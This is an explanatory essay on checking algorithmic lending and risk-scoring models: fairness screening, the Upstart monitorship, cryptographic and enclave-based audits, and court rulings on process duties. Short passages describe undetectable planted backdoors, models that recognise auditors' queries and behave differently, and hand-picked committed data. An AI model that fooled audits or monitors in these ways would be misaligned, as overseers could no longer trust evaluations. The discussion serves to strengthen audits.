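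Results for small groups are subject to sampling error. When a lender estimates applicants' race and sex, a mistake about either also puts the applicant in the wrong combination. A regulator can still learn a good deal from a plain list of the combinations the lender checked and those it skipped.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

When a model fails, the lender can look for another that does the same job with a smaller disparity. The American legal doctrine of disparate impact encourages this, though its place in credit law is now disputed. Under the doctrine, a practice can be unlawful even if nobody meant to discriminate. A court asks whether the practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whether it serves a legitimate business need, and whether a less discriminatory alternative would also serve that need.

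Such alternatives often exist because many models can be almost equally accurate. Training usually involves chance, for example in the starting weights or the order of the records. Two versions of the lender's network may both be right about 90% of borrowers but wrong about different people, and one version's mistakes may fall more heavily on women. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a less discriminatory alternative almost always exists when a model has a disparate impact, and that businesses should make reasonable efforts to find it.

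Experiments suggest that such searches are worthwhile. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) retrained models thousands of times on public data, including mortgage records. The difference in selection rates between groups often varied by about 20% from the best model to the worst, while accuracy mostly varied by less than 5%. Training each of these small models cost about $0.00004, but a large lender's models would cost more.

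Critics of such a duty object that the search might never end, since the next model could always be better. Hays and colleagues answer this with a rule for stopping. After training *t* models, a lender can say with 95% confidence that the chance of the next one beating the best so far is no higher than:

1 − [(*t* − 1)/0.05 + 1]^(−1/(*t* − 1))

After 100 models, this limit is about 7.4%. If the smallest gap in approvals so far is seven percentage points, the next model can remove at most seven points, so the expected improvement is at most 7.4% of seven, or about half a point. After 1,000 models, the expected improvement is at most 0.07 of a point. The lender can stop when the possible improvement is no longer worth the cost of training another model, and can show a court the calculation. In the experiments, the actual expected gain fell to hundredths of a percent per model after about 60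 models.

This guarantee depends on an assumption about measurement errors and applies only to repeated runs of the same training procedure. Training a thousand versions of the hospital software to predict costs would not have shown what happens when a model predicts illness instead. The winning model's small gap may also be partly luck after so many attempts, so the lender should measure the gap again on new records.

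Fresh records also matter when someone else proposes the alternative. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, describe a rule that approves exactly the people who repaid in the lender's old records and everyone in its records of recent applicants. The rule has perfect accuracy on the old records and no disparity on the recent ones, but it is useless for lending. A court comparing a rejected applicant's proposed model with the lender's may have no unseen records on which to test either. Laufer and colleagues conclude that the court must therefore consider whether the alternative is reasonable, as well as its measured performance. For example, the court could ask whether the alternative is much more complicated than the original.

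The lender's disclosure should say how many models it trained, how it varied them, and why it chose the one it kept. It might report that it trained 400 versions, 30 came within one percentage point of the best accuracy, and the gap between men and women among these 30 ranged from three to eleven points. If the lender kept a model with a five-point gap because the model with a three-point gap refused many more older applicants, a regulator can question that reason.

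Search methods differ greatly. Most people who described theirs to Black and colleagues removed one input at a time and retrained the model. A few trained thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1–2% of the best. Someone who learns only that a lender "searched for alternatives" cannot tell which method it used.

### What happens after a failure

A failed screening may have no effect on the model. Black and colleagues found that fair-lending staff usually advise, while executives decide whether a less discriminatory model is worth its cost. Some modelling teams refused to accept any loss of performance for a fairer model. Two participants pointed out that the same teams tolerated larger losses when a model became outdated. A lender that waits for accuracy to fall by 5% before rebuilding a model seems to have little reason to reject a fairer one that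 is 1% less accurate.

Separating the developers who build a model from the people who screen it can also make problems harder to fix. Many lenders do not let developers see applicants' race, or even the screening results, because they fear that using this information would itself count as discrimination. One engineer said developers were told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. Another lender gave developers an automatic estimate of bias but limited how often they could run it, in case they used repeated runs to work out applicants' race.

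These arrangements affect how an outsider should read a screening report. "The model failed, and we revised it" could mean that engineers studied the disparity and corrected its cause, or that they made changes almost blindly until the model passed.

### The Upstart monitorship

The fullest public account of screening a commercial lending model comes from Upstart, whose model approves and prices loans for partner banks. The model predicts whether borrowers will default or repay early, partly from information about their education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that people who had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students were paying more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this.

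That November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, required Upstart to test its model for adverse impact and research less discriminatory alternatives. In December, Upstart, the advocacy group and a civil rights organisation signed an agreement to appoint Relman Colfax as an independent monitor (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020).

Before the monitoring began, Upstart had stopped grouping colleges by their students' entrance-test scores and started grouping them by graduates' average income. It had also adjusted the incomes so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one minority group had the same average as other colleges. The monitor examined the model only after this, so its results do not show whether the changes helped.

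The monitor first looked for close proxies, which are inputs that predict default solely or largely because they correlate with a characteristic such as race. It found no evidence of any. Some inputs could predict whether a borrower was 62 or older, but this did not seem to be the main reason they helped predict default. The monitor then compared approvals and found an impact ratio below 0.90 for Black applicants relative to white applicants. No other group it tested fell below that threshold.

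Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes the search for alternatives that this finding prompted. The monitor tried different combinations of Upstart's inputs and different training settings. It judged each candidate by its impact ratios and by Upstart's error score, on which lower is better. It focused mainly on two candidates.

| Compared with Upstart's existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
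|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher, and at least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for Upstart's partners | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |
| Monitor's conclusion | Probably acceptable | Not recommended |

The profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are correct. The monitor treated the estimates with caution because it had found signs that the model overestimated defaults. Model 2 predicted default alone practically as well as the existing model did. Its extra error was therefore probably in predicting early repayment, which matters to investors but is no reason to think that borrowers could not afford their loans.

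Upstart and the monitor disagreed about how much accuracy a fairer model may lose. The monitor calculated that the existing model's average error score could easily vary by 10 points either way from one set of test records to another. Upstart already used a model with that much uncertainty, so the monitor argued that an alternative whose score fell within the same range should be good enough. Upstart instead compared the two models on the same records and counted a consistent difference as a real loss.

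Upstart's method is better for finding out which model is more accurate. Both models will do badly on an unusually difficult batch of records, so comparing them on the same batch removes this source of chance. But with enough records, such a comparison can detect a difference too small to matter. The monitor was right to ask how large the loss was, although its range is a strange measure of what a business can afford. The monitor estimated that the range would shrink from 10 points to about 5 if Upstart used fifteen batches of test records instead of five, but a bad prediction would cost the same. A limit expressed in money, or based on how much deterioration the lender accepts in other circumstances, would be easier to defend.

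The monitor also compared a simplified version of Upstart's model with a fairer alternative on later loans. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on records from the original period but only 0.4 points worse on the later ones. This suggests that small differences in testing may not last, but the evidence is fairly weak because the monitor had used some of the later records to decide which inputs the alternative should omit.

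Upstart replaced its model before the monitor finished, so Model 2 was already out of date. According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, but the two sides never agreed on how much loss of accuracy was acceptable. Upstart said the monitor's approach would compromise its models and offered its own method of finding alternatives, which the monitor did not verify. Because of this newer method's cost, Upstart planned to use it for approval disparities only when a ratio fell below 0.80, and to use an older method for ratios between 0.80 and 0.90.

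The monitor warned that even elaborate screening may become "window-dressing" if an alternative must match the existing model's accuracy exactly. This seems right, because engineers have already tuned the existing model to do well on the accuracy measure. An outsider who knew that Upstart screened its model at 0.90 and searched for alternatives, but not how accurate those alternatives had to be, would probably overestimate how often the screening changed the model.

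Even these reports leave out a good deal. The public versions protect commercial secrets by saying only that the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 and by not defining the error score. They also describe the candidate models as "numerous" without giving a number. A reader can therefore follow the monitor's reasoning closely but cannot check its conclusion.

### American credit law in late 2026

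The legal pressure to do this kind of screening has weakened. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule, effective 21 July 2026, that removes disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau adopted the rule as proposed despite about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. According to KPMG (2026), the bureau now reads the Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" a characteristic as excluding unintended effects.

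A regulator's reading does not settle what the Act means. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently found that it prohibits disparate impact, but according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it is unclear whether they will accept the bureau's new view. The rule also does not change the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. An applicant refused an ordinary personal loan can therefore still argue that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits disparate impact, but she can no longer cite the regulation in support.

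Even so, lenders will probably screen less thoroughly. The people Black and colleagues interviewed worried more about regular examinations by regulators than about lawsuits. One lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". The new rule also restricts special programmes that offer credit on better terms to disadvantaged groups. Upstart had proposed such a programme during its dispute with the monitor, but the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) says the rule practically eliminates those run for profit.

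### Faults that nobody named

Screening can find only the faults that someone decided to look for. US law prohibits credit discrimination on many grounds, including religion and marital status. But an engineer told Black and colleagues that lenders mostly screened credit models for discrimination by race and sex, because regulators seemed satisfied with that. A model that disadvantaged widowed applicants could therefore pass this screening.

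The Upstart monitor, Relman Colfax, looked for proxies among individual inputs. A complex model also combines inputs internally, and two facts that reveal little about race separately may reveal a great deal together. Relman Colfax acknowledged that its method could not detect such combinations, so its failure to find proxies does not prove that there were none.

The monitor also examined only people who had applied and met at least one partner bank's basic requirements. If a lender advertises only to the wealthiest members of a minority group, those members may be approved as often as everyone else, giving an impact ratio of 1.00, even though most of the group never gets the chance to apply.

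These gaps are accidental, and a more careful lender could narrow them by screening for more things. Deliberate faults can be harder to find. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can plant in some models a flaw that no practical test will detect.

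## How outsiders can check that the account is true

Everything a lender discloses about how it trained, tested and screened its model is its own account, and it wants to look good. It could report that it tested version 7 of the model once when it had tested it twenty times. It could also describe its tests truthfully and then use a different model on its customers.

Cofone and Strandburg propose that regulators start with error rates, which an organisation can publish without exposing trade secrets or helping applicants game the system. If the errors fall much more heavily on one group, or mostly go in one direction, the organisation would have to justify the pattern or disclose more. This gives regulators an easy way to decide where to investigate further. But the organisation calculates the error rates itself, so someone else has to check them too.

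### Auditors and what they can see

The lender's own reviewers can see the most, including the weights, the loan files and the results of versions that failed. But they work for executives who want to use the model, and the lender chooses which findings to publish. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) observed that developers still did most evaluations of proprietary systems in-house and disclosed the results selectively.

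An outside firm that the lender pays has a reputation to protect, but it also wants to be hired again, and its contract may limit which files it can open. Auditors who do not need the lender's money, such as regulators and university teams, often have the least evidence. Without legal powers, they may see no more than any customer does.

Casper and colleagues distinguish several kinds of access, which allow very different audits.

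| Access | What an auditor of the lender could do | What the auditor could not find out |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send invented applications that differ only in postcode, and compare the answers | How the model reached its answers, and whether the lender uses the same model on real applicants |
| The model itself | Calculate which small changes to an application move the estimate most, and test whether the network's intermediate sums reveal a borrower's sex | Where the training records came from, and how many versions failed |
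| Data and records | Look for missing borrowers, read the lender's own test results, and see what managers did about them | How the model treats new cases, unless the auditor can also run it |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least query access, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system. It also says that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That is true only if the lender answers the auditor's queries with the same model it uses on customers. Volkswagen's engine software recognised emissions tests and reduced exhaust fumes only during the tests. A lender could similarly recognise queries from an auditor's account and answer them with a different model.

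Random queries also tend to miss rare faults. Suppose the network gives absurd estimates for one application in 100,000. An auditor who sends 10,000 random applications has a 90% chance of missing the fault, because 0.99999^10,000 is about 0.90. An auditor with the weights can search directly for the worst cases by calculating which change to an application would raise the estimate fastest, making that change, and repeating the process.

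With access to the lender's records, an auditor could see who is missing from the training data and what the engineers had already tested, and then concentrate on what they hadn't. A thorough audit needs both the records and the model.

Developers worry that auditors will leak their models, and Casper and colleagues describe several precautions. Developers can give auditors an interface for running almost any analysis on the weights without copying them, or have auditors work on the developer's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. Financial auditors accept duties of confidentiality, and American law restricts their conflicts of interest. Similar rules would make it easier to trust an auditor that the lender pays. Casper and colleagues also want audit reports to state what access the auditors had, because readers can't tell from the word "audit" alone.

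### Procedural regularity

Even a perfect audit covers only the model the auditor saw. If the lender installs another model the next day, or keeps a second one for certain customers, nobody can tell from the audit report. Publishing the source code would not help, because readers could not tell whether the lender ran that code on a particular applicant.

What outsiders need here is evidence of procedural regularity, the subject of work by Joshua Kroll and colleagues that *accountable algorithms* (2016) summarises. For the lender, it involves four things:

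- It uses the same rule for everyone.
- It fixes the rule before it knows who will apply.
- It can reproduce each decision from the rule and the applicant's record.
- It has no influence over any random numbers that affect the result.

Fixing the rule in advance makes it harder to design one that targets a particular person. A model that marked down people with a certain postcode, sex and birth month might affect only a few customers, or just one.

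Kroll and colleagues showed how the lender could use two cryptographic tools to prove all this while keeping its model secret. A commitment is like a sealed envelope. Nobody else can read the contents, and the person who sealed it cannot change them later. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

### A refusal with a proof attached

The lender could use these tools as follows.

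1. On 1 March it puts the network's weights and the 15% cut-off into one file and adds a long random number. It then runs the file through a hash function, a program that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight would change the string completely. The lender publishes the string somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper.
2. The applicant applies on 10 March. The lender makes a second commitment, to her record, and gives her the random number it used so that she can check what the commitment contains.
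3. The network returns 19%, and the lender refuses her. It commits to this result too.
4. The lender sends her a zero-knowledge proof that the model in the published commitment, applied to her record, gives 19% and a refusal.
5. Her adviser checks the proof with ordinary software. Neither of them ever sees the weights.

The random numbers keep the contents secret. Without them, anyone could hash all 101 whole percentages and see which one matched the lender's commitment.

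An outsider can check a calculation without seeing the numbers in it. The lender can write the network's multiplications and additions as a long list of equations. Many proof systems combine such a list into a polynomial, an expression like 3*x*² + 5*x* + 1, which equals zero everywhere only if every equation holds. If a polynomial with highest power *d* is not zero everywhere, it can equal zero at no more than *d* points. Suppose *d* is a million and the checker picks a point at random from 2^124 possibilities. A lender with even one false equation would then pass the check with a probability of at most about 1 in 2^104, so checking one random point is almost as good as checking every equation.

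The lender has to commit to its polynomial before it learns the point at which it must evaluate it. In practice, a hash of the lender's commitments selects the point, so the lender cannot choose an easy one and anyone can repeat the check later. The lender also mixes random numbers into the polynomial so that the values it reveals contain no information about the weights.

The applicant now knows that the lender judged her with a model it had fixed before she applied, though she still does not know why the network gave her 19%. If every applicant's proof refers to the same published string, she also knows that the lender used the same model for all of them. Because she can open the commitment to her own record, she would notice if someone had entered her debts as £12,000 instead of £7,000.

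Random choices need extra care. The lender might grant loans to a random sample of the people its model would refuse, to learn whether they repay. But it could repeat the draw until a manager's friend won. To prevent this, the lender can commit to a random number in advance and combine it with numbers that applicants write on their forms to determine the draw.

A dishonest lender can refuse to open its commitment or claim to have lost the file. A court could then assume that the contents would hurt the lender's case, as courts sometimes do when a party destroys evidence. If the lender obeys an order to open the commitment, the judge can be sure that the model is the one the lender committed to on 1 March.

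Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied to Kroll and colleagues that technical tools alone cannot prevent discrimination, because its causes often lie in wider social processes rather than in the code. This is correct, since a model that gives women lower scores because their credit histories look short can satisfy all four requirements. But Kroll and colleagues present procedural regularity as a basis for investigating discrimination. A regulator that finds bias in the committed model will at least know which customers it affected.

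### The cost of proving a decision in late 2026

The lender's network might have ten thousand weights, so proofs of its decisions should take little computation to produce. Proofs of a language model's outputs take much more, because the model may use billions of weights to produce each token, a piece of text about as long as a short word.

Four systems give an idea of how much computing these proofs take. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) uses DeepProve on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports figures for zkLLM, an older research system. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes a faster system that runs on a single graphics processor. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) introduces FlashProve, which handles the largest model of the four.

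| System | Model and number of weights | Proving time | Proof size | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large, 0.8 billion | 526 seconds for 16 tokens, without a graphics processor | Not given | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B, 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run | 0.18 MB | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 141 MB | Solberg |
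| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Solberg |

The hardware differs, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but Solberg calculates that zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per weight and token. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, though proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. Such overhead would be prohibitive for a popular chatbot, but a lender that has a language model read one letter before lending £5,000 could easily afford it.

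Each of Sable's proofs leaks a little information about the model's weights, so they are not zero-knowledge. About 19,000 proofs would reveal the whole model. That does no harm if the weights are already public, but a company that keeps its weights secret would need something like FlashProve, which hides them. By default, though, FlashProve's proof covers only one token, the model's most likely next token after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard.

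Both systems' proofs also cover a slightly different model from the usual one. Language models normally calculate with rounded decimals, so the order of additions can change the result, but a proof needs exact whole numbers. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the usual version at 86.3% of positions. Unless the provider also serves customers with the whole-number version, the proof covers a model that customers are not using. Solberg's software for serving the whole-number version was about as fast as a common compressed version when serving one request at a time, but slower when serving 32 at once.

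*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proves only randomly chosen parts of the calculation, without changing the provider's usual software, and allows for small rounding differences. If half of the calculation is bad, *k* random samples all miss the bad parts with probability (1/2)^*k*. With 105 samples, a provider is very unlikely to escape detection even if it makes 2^64 attempts. But at the default setting, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering this limit from a half to a tenth raises the total number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and makes proving take about 6.6 times as long.

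### Proofs of fairness and training

The lender can use the same tools to prove a statement about its model as a whole. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that certifies the fairness of fully connected networks, the kind the lender uses, without revealing the weights. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) describes OATH, in which the lender would commit to its model and a set of test records. It would then adjust its cut-offs in private and prove that the remaining gap between groups is no larger than a known correction method would have left.

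*FairZK* (2025) calculates a measure of fairness from the model's weights and some summary figures about the applicants. This avoids running the model on thousands of records, the step that takes the most computation. The calculation took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million weights. However, the measure is less direct than a count of how many women the model approved, which a regulator would probably prefer.

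Proving how the lender trained its model takes much more work than proving one decision. Suppose the training program goes through the 80,000 records 100 times, making 8 million estimates. Working out how to adjust the weights after each estimate takes about twice as much arithmetic as the estimate itself, so training takes about 24 million times as much calculation as one decision. If a proof for one decision took a hundredth of a second, and the time grew in proportion to the calculation, a proof of the training would take nearly three days. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that training is often randomised and that each step depends on the ones before.

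The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes work that could prove training only for logistic regressions, simple models that multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. Confidential-PROFITT, one of the systems in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, proves that a developer trained a decision tree under stated fairness limits. *ZKBoost* (2026) covers XGBoost models, which combine many decision trees and are often used on tables of data. Researchers later showed that some early schemes for proving training were unreliable.

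*zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proofs for language models with up to 13 billion weights. For the largest model, the proof took 131 seconds on a 512-token challenge. Committing to the weights first would take about half an hour at the reported rate. These figures cover a check on the committed weights, not a proof of every training step.

ZkAudit, also described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, is probably the most useful design for a regulator. The lender first commits to its training records and weights, and proves that training on those records produced those weights. Later, an auditor can choose almost any calculation on the records or the model, such as the default rate among women under 25, and the lender returns the answer with a proof. Because the lender does not know in advance which calculations the auditor will choose, it cannot tune its model to them.

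A proof of training does not show how many models the lender trained and discarded. *ZKBoost* defines the guarantee as showing that whoever produces a valid proof knows a dataset from which the stated procedure yields the model. The lender could train 20 models, discard 19 and still produce a valid proof for the last. A regulator needs the number of failed versions to interpret the test results, and would still have to take the lender's word for it.

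### Tests inside sealed hardware

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) replaces most of the mathematics with a special computer chip. The chip can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area that even the machine's owner cannot look into. It can also issue an attestation, a statement of exactly which software is running, signed with a secret key that nobody can extract.

In an audit, a regulator and the lender would first check the enclave's attestation. The lender then encrypts and sends its weights, and the regulator does the same with its test program and test records. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score, along with hashes of the model and the test. When someone later applies for a loan, another enclave checks that the lender has loaded the same model, makes the decision, and gives the applicant a signed statement linking the decision to the published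 score.

Neither side sees the other's confidential information. This helps the regulator as much as the lender, because the lender cannot prepare its model for test records it has never seen.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this with a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, on three standard tests of 500 questions each. It scored 51.4% on exam-style questions, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor. It produced 1.84 tokens per second instead of 202, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. (The paper gives a ratio of 21.7, but that matches the cost of using an ordinary processor without an enclave.) The researchers think graphics processors with enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times. The lender's small network would run quickly even on the slow version.

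The weakness is that everyone has to trust the chip's maker, in this case Amazon. Song objects that attestation only moves the trust to the maker's keys and software, and researchers have found ways to attack several kinds of enclave. The lender could run the same test on chips from different makers so that a regulator could choose which maker to trust, but then breaking any one enclave would be enough to leak the model. This risk seems acceptable if the regulator mainly wants to know whether the lender ran the agreed test. A mathematical proof is better where cheating could be very profitable, or where people may want to check a decision many years later.

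### What a proof takes as given

All these methods show that a certain calculation on certain data gave a certain result, but not whether the calculation or the data were the right ones to use. The vendor of the hospital software, for example, could have proved that its model predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, but not that cost was a fair measure of need. A proof of the lender's 90% accuracy would reveal little about the people the lender used to turn away.

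A proof about the model also doesn't cover what staff do afterwards. If branch managers can overrule a refusal for customers they like, the lender may apply its model consistently and still treat people differently.

The most serious problem is that the records themselves may be unreliable. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) assumes that the committed data are authentic, and notes that earlier work on proofs of training does the same. These methods don't defend against a developer that invents or hand-picks its data.

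A lender could easily cheat in this way. Suppose its test records cover 10,000 men and 10,000 women, and the model approves 60% of the men and 45% of the women. The lender deletes the records of 2,500 women the model refused and commits to the rest. The model now approves 4,500 of the remaining 7,500 women, or 60%, the same rate as for men. The lender can then produce a valid zero-knowledge proof that the committed records show no gap.

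An auditor with access to outside records could catch this omission without cryptography. Credit reference agencies keep their own lists of borrowers, so the auditor could pick 20 women at random from an agency's list of the lender's customers in the test period and look for each in the committed records. Since a quarter of the women are missing, the chance of finding all 20 is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%.

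## How courts have used process information

Judges can check an organisation's account without cryptography, by ordering people to produce documents and sign statements and by punishing them for lying. In the leading cases on opaque systems, they have asked mostly about what the organisation did to check its system and very little about the system's internal logic.

Courts have practical reasons for using process information. A dated test report stays the same, although the model may have changed by the time a court hears the case. A judge can also ask whether the organisation took the steps that a reasonable one would have taken, as courts do when a patient accuses a surgeon of negligence. This does not require anyone to understand the model's weights. Finally, the people responsible for each step can give witness statements, including the officer who counted the model's mistakes and the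 manager who chose the supplier.

### Facial recognition in South Wales

Between May 2017 and April 2019, South Wales Police tried out live facial recognition about 50 times. Cameras on vans and poles filmed passers-by. Software from NEC turned each face into a set of measurements and compared them with those of the faces on a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people. Each comparison produced a similarity score. If the score passed a threshold, the software alerted an officer, who compared the two pictures before deciding whether to act. The software immediately deleted the measurements of anyone who did not trigger an alert. It may have scanned 500,000 faces in all.

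Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was twice near facial recognition cameras used by South Wales Police, once in a Cardiff shopping street and once outside a defence exhibition. He was not on a watchlist. He sued the force and lost in 2019, but the Court of Appeal upheld three of his five grounds in *R (Bridges) v The Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Two concerned privacy and data protection. The third concerned the public sector equality duty, which requires British public authorities to consider how their policies may affect people of different races and sexes, among other groups.

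Bridges argued that the software might raise false alerts more often for women and ethnic minorities, and that the force had not tried to find out. His expert, the American computer scientist Anil Jain, said that such software can be biased if its training data includes few people from some groups, and that the force did not seem to know what data NEC had used.

Paul Roberts, a manager at an NEC subsidiary, replied that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities. He would not release the data's precise make-up, scale or sources, which he said were commercially sensitive. Jain answered that this was not enough to rule out bias. He was right, since balanced data do not guarantee equal error rates. But even the full breakdown that Jain wanted would not have settled the matter, which required testing the finished software.

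### What 290 alerts could show

The force did have some results. Dominic Edgell, a police constable, reviewed about a year of deployments, in which the software raised 290 alerts.

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 64 | 18 | 82 |
| False alerts | 124 | 84 | 208 |
| Share of alerts that were false | 66% | 82% | 72% |

Edgell concluded that he had seen no bias by gender or ethnicity. Many of the false alerts for women involved just two people on the watchlists, whose features were so ordinary that many other faces resembled them. (The supplier's word for such a person is a "lamb".)

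The gap between 66% and 82% looks like bias against women, but it does not establish that. If few wanted women happened to walk past, most alerts for women would be false even if the software were equally accurate for both sexes. What matters to an innocent passer-by is the false positive rate, here the share of innocent people scanned who set off an alert. Edgell knew how many false alerts there were, but not how many men and women had walked past without causing one. Suppose there were 100,000 innocent passers-by:

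| Women's share of the crowd | False alerts per 10,000 women | False alerts per 10,000 men |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.8 | 24.8 |
| 40% | 21.0 | 20.7 |
| 25% | 33.6 | 16.5 |

The same 208 false alerts could therefore come from software with a higher false-alert rate for men, an equal rate for both sexes, or a rate twice as high for women.

The figures for ethnicity are even less informative. Edgell classed 98.5% of the people who caused false alerts as white north European, which leaves about three false alerts for everyone else. Nobody could turn those three into a rate without knowing how many people from other ethnic groups the cameras scanned, and a rate based on so few alerts would be very uncertain anyway. The count also omits anyone on a watchlist whom the software failed to recognise, so nobody could use it to tell whether the software missed some groups more often.

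The Court of Appeal accepted that the force could not have known the make-up of the crowds, because it deleted the data to protect people's privacy. But the force could still have tested the software, for example by asking volunteers of known sex and ethnicity to walk past the cameras.

### A duty to find out

The lower court had rejected the equality claim partly because nobody had shown that this particular software was biased. The Court of Appeal said this put "the cart before the horse". The duty exists to stop authorities overlooking things they ought to know, so an authority that lacks relevant information must try to get it.

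The court also held that the force could not delegate the duty. The force had to make its own enquiries and could not rely on NEC's assurances instead, though NEC might have understandable reasons for secrecy. Having an officer check every alert was not enough, because people also misidentify strangers, and checking alerts one at a time did not show whether the software was biased. The force was still bound by the duty during a trial deployment. The judges thought that, if anything, an authority most needs to gather such information during a trial.

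The judges described the duty as one "of process and not outcome". They said it mattered because good processes tend to produce better-informed decisions and help make authorities accountable, whatever the outcome, and because it reassures members of the public that somebody considered their interests. The police force had breached the duty by never satisfying itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable bias.

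According to the Court of Appeal's press summary, there was no clear evidence that the software was biased. Much like the careless lender, the force was at fault for not checking its software, even if the software turns out to be fair.

The judgment required reasonable steps but did not specify how thorough a check must be. It set no minimum number of test subjects and no maximum gap between groups. The only remedy was a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully.

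### Risk scores for Indigenous prisoners

Canada's highest court had reached a similar result two years earlier. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, objected to five tests that the prison service used to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. Matychuk notes in *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success in the SCC's* that the results can affect a prisoner's security level, parole and escorted leave. The developers had built and tried out the tests mainly on non-Indigenous people, and no research had confirmed that they were valid for Indigenous people like Ewert.

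In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that the prison service had breached its legal duty to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners is accurate. The service knew of concerns that its tests might give wrong results for Indigenous prisoners, but it kept using them without investigating. An appeal court had ruled against Ewert, the prisoner who brought the case, because he had not proved that the tests gave wrong results for Indigenous prisoners. The majority held that he did not have to prove this. According to the Yellowhead Institute (2018), an Indigenous-led research centre, the service never completed research that it had said in 2005 it would do.

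Two judges dissented because they read the law as requiring accurate records, such as the correct date of a conviction, but not valid methods of prediction. That reading would leave a prisoner with little protection, since a test can lead to a false conclusion even when the file is accurate.

The Canadian ruling is more specific than the British one about what was missing, which was a study of how well the tests work for Indigenous prisoners. Ewert won his claim about process because this research had not been done. That did not establish that the tests violated his constitutional rights, including his right to equality. The court rejected those claims for lack of evidence, and his discrimination claim failed partly because the same research was missing.

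### Warnings in place of the formula

Defendants in the United States have relied mostly on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Courts there have no general equality duty like Britain's to apply. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges in Wisconsin, and the report prepared for his sentencing included high risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program. The judge mentioned the scores, among other factors, and refused him probation. The maker of COMPAS would not reveal how the program weighed the facts about a defendant, so Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores.

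In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against Loomis and allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores under certain conditions. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) lists these conditions. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any report with a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings about the score's limitations.

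The warnings include that the maker keeps its method secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, that some studies have questioned whether the program rates too many members of minorities as high-risk, and that nobody has completed a validation study on Wisconsin's population. Midpage's *State v. Eric L. Loomis* confirms that the state had not finished its own study at the time.

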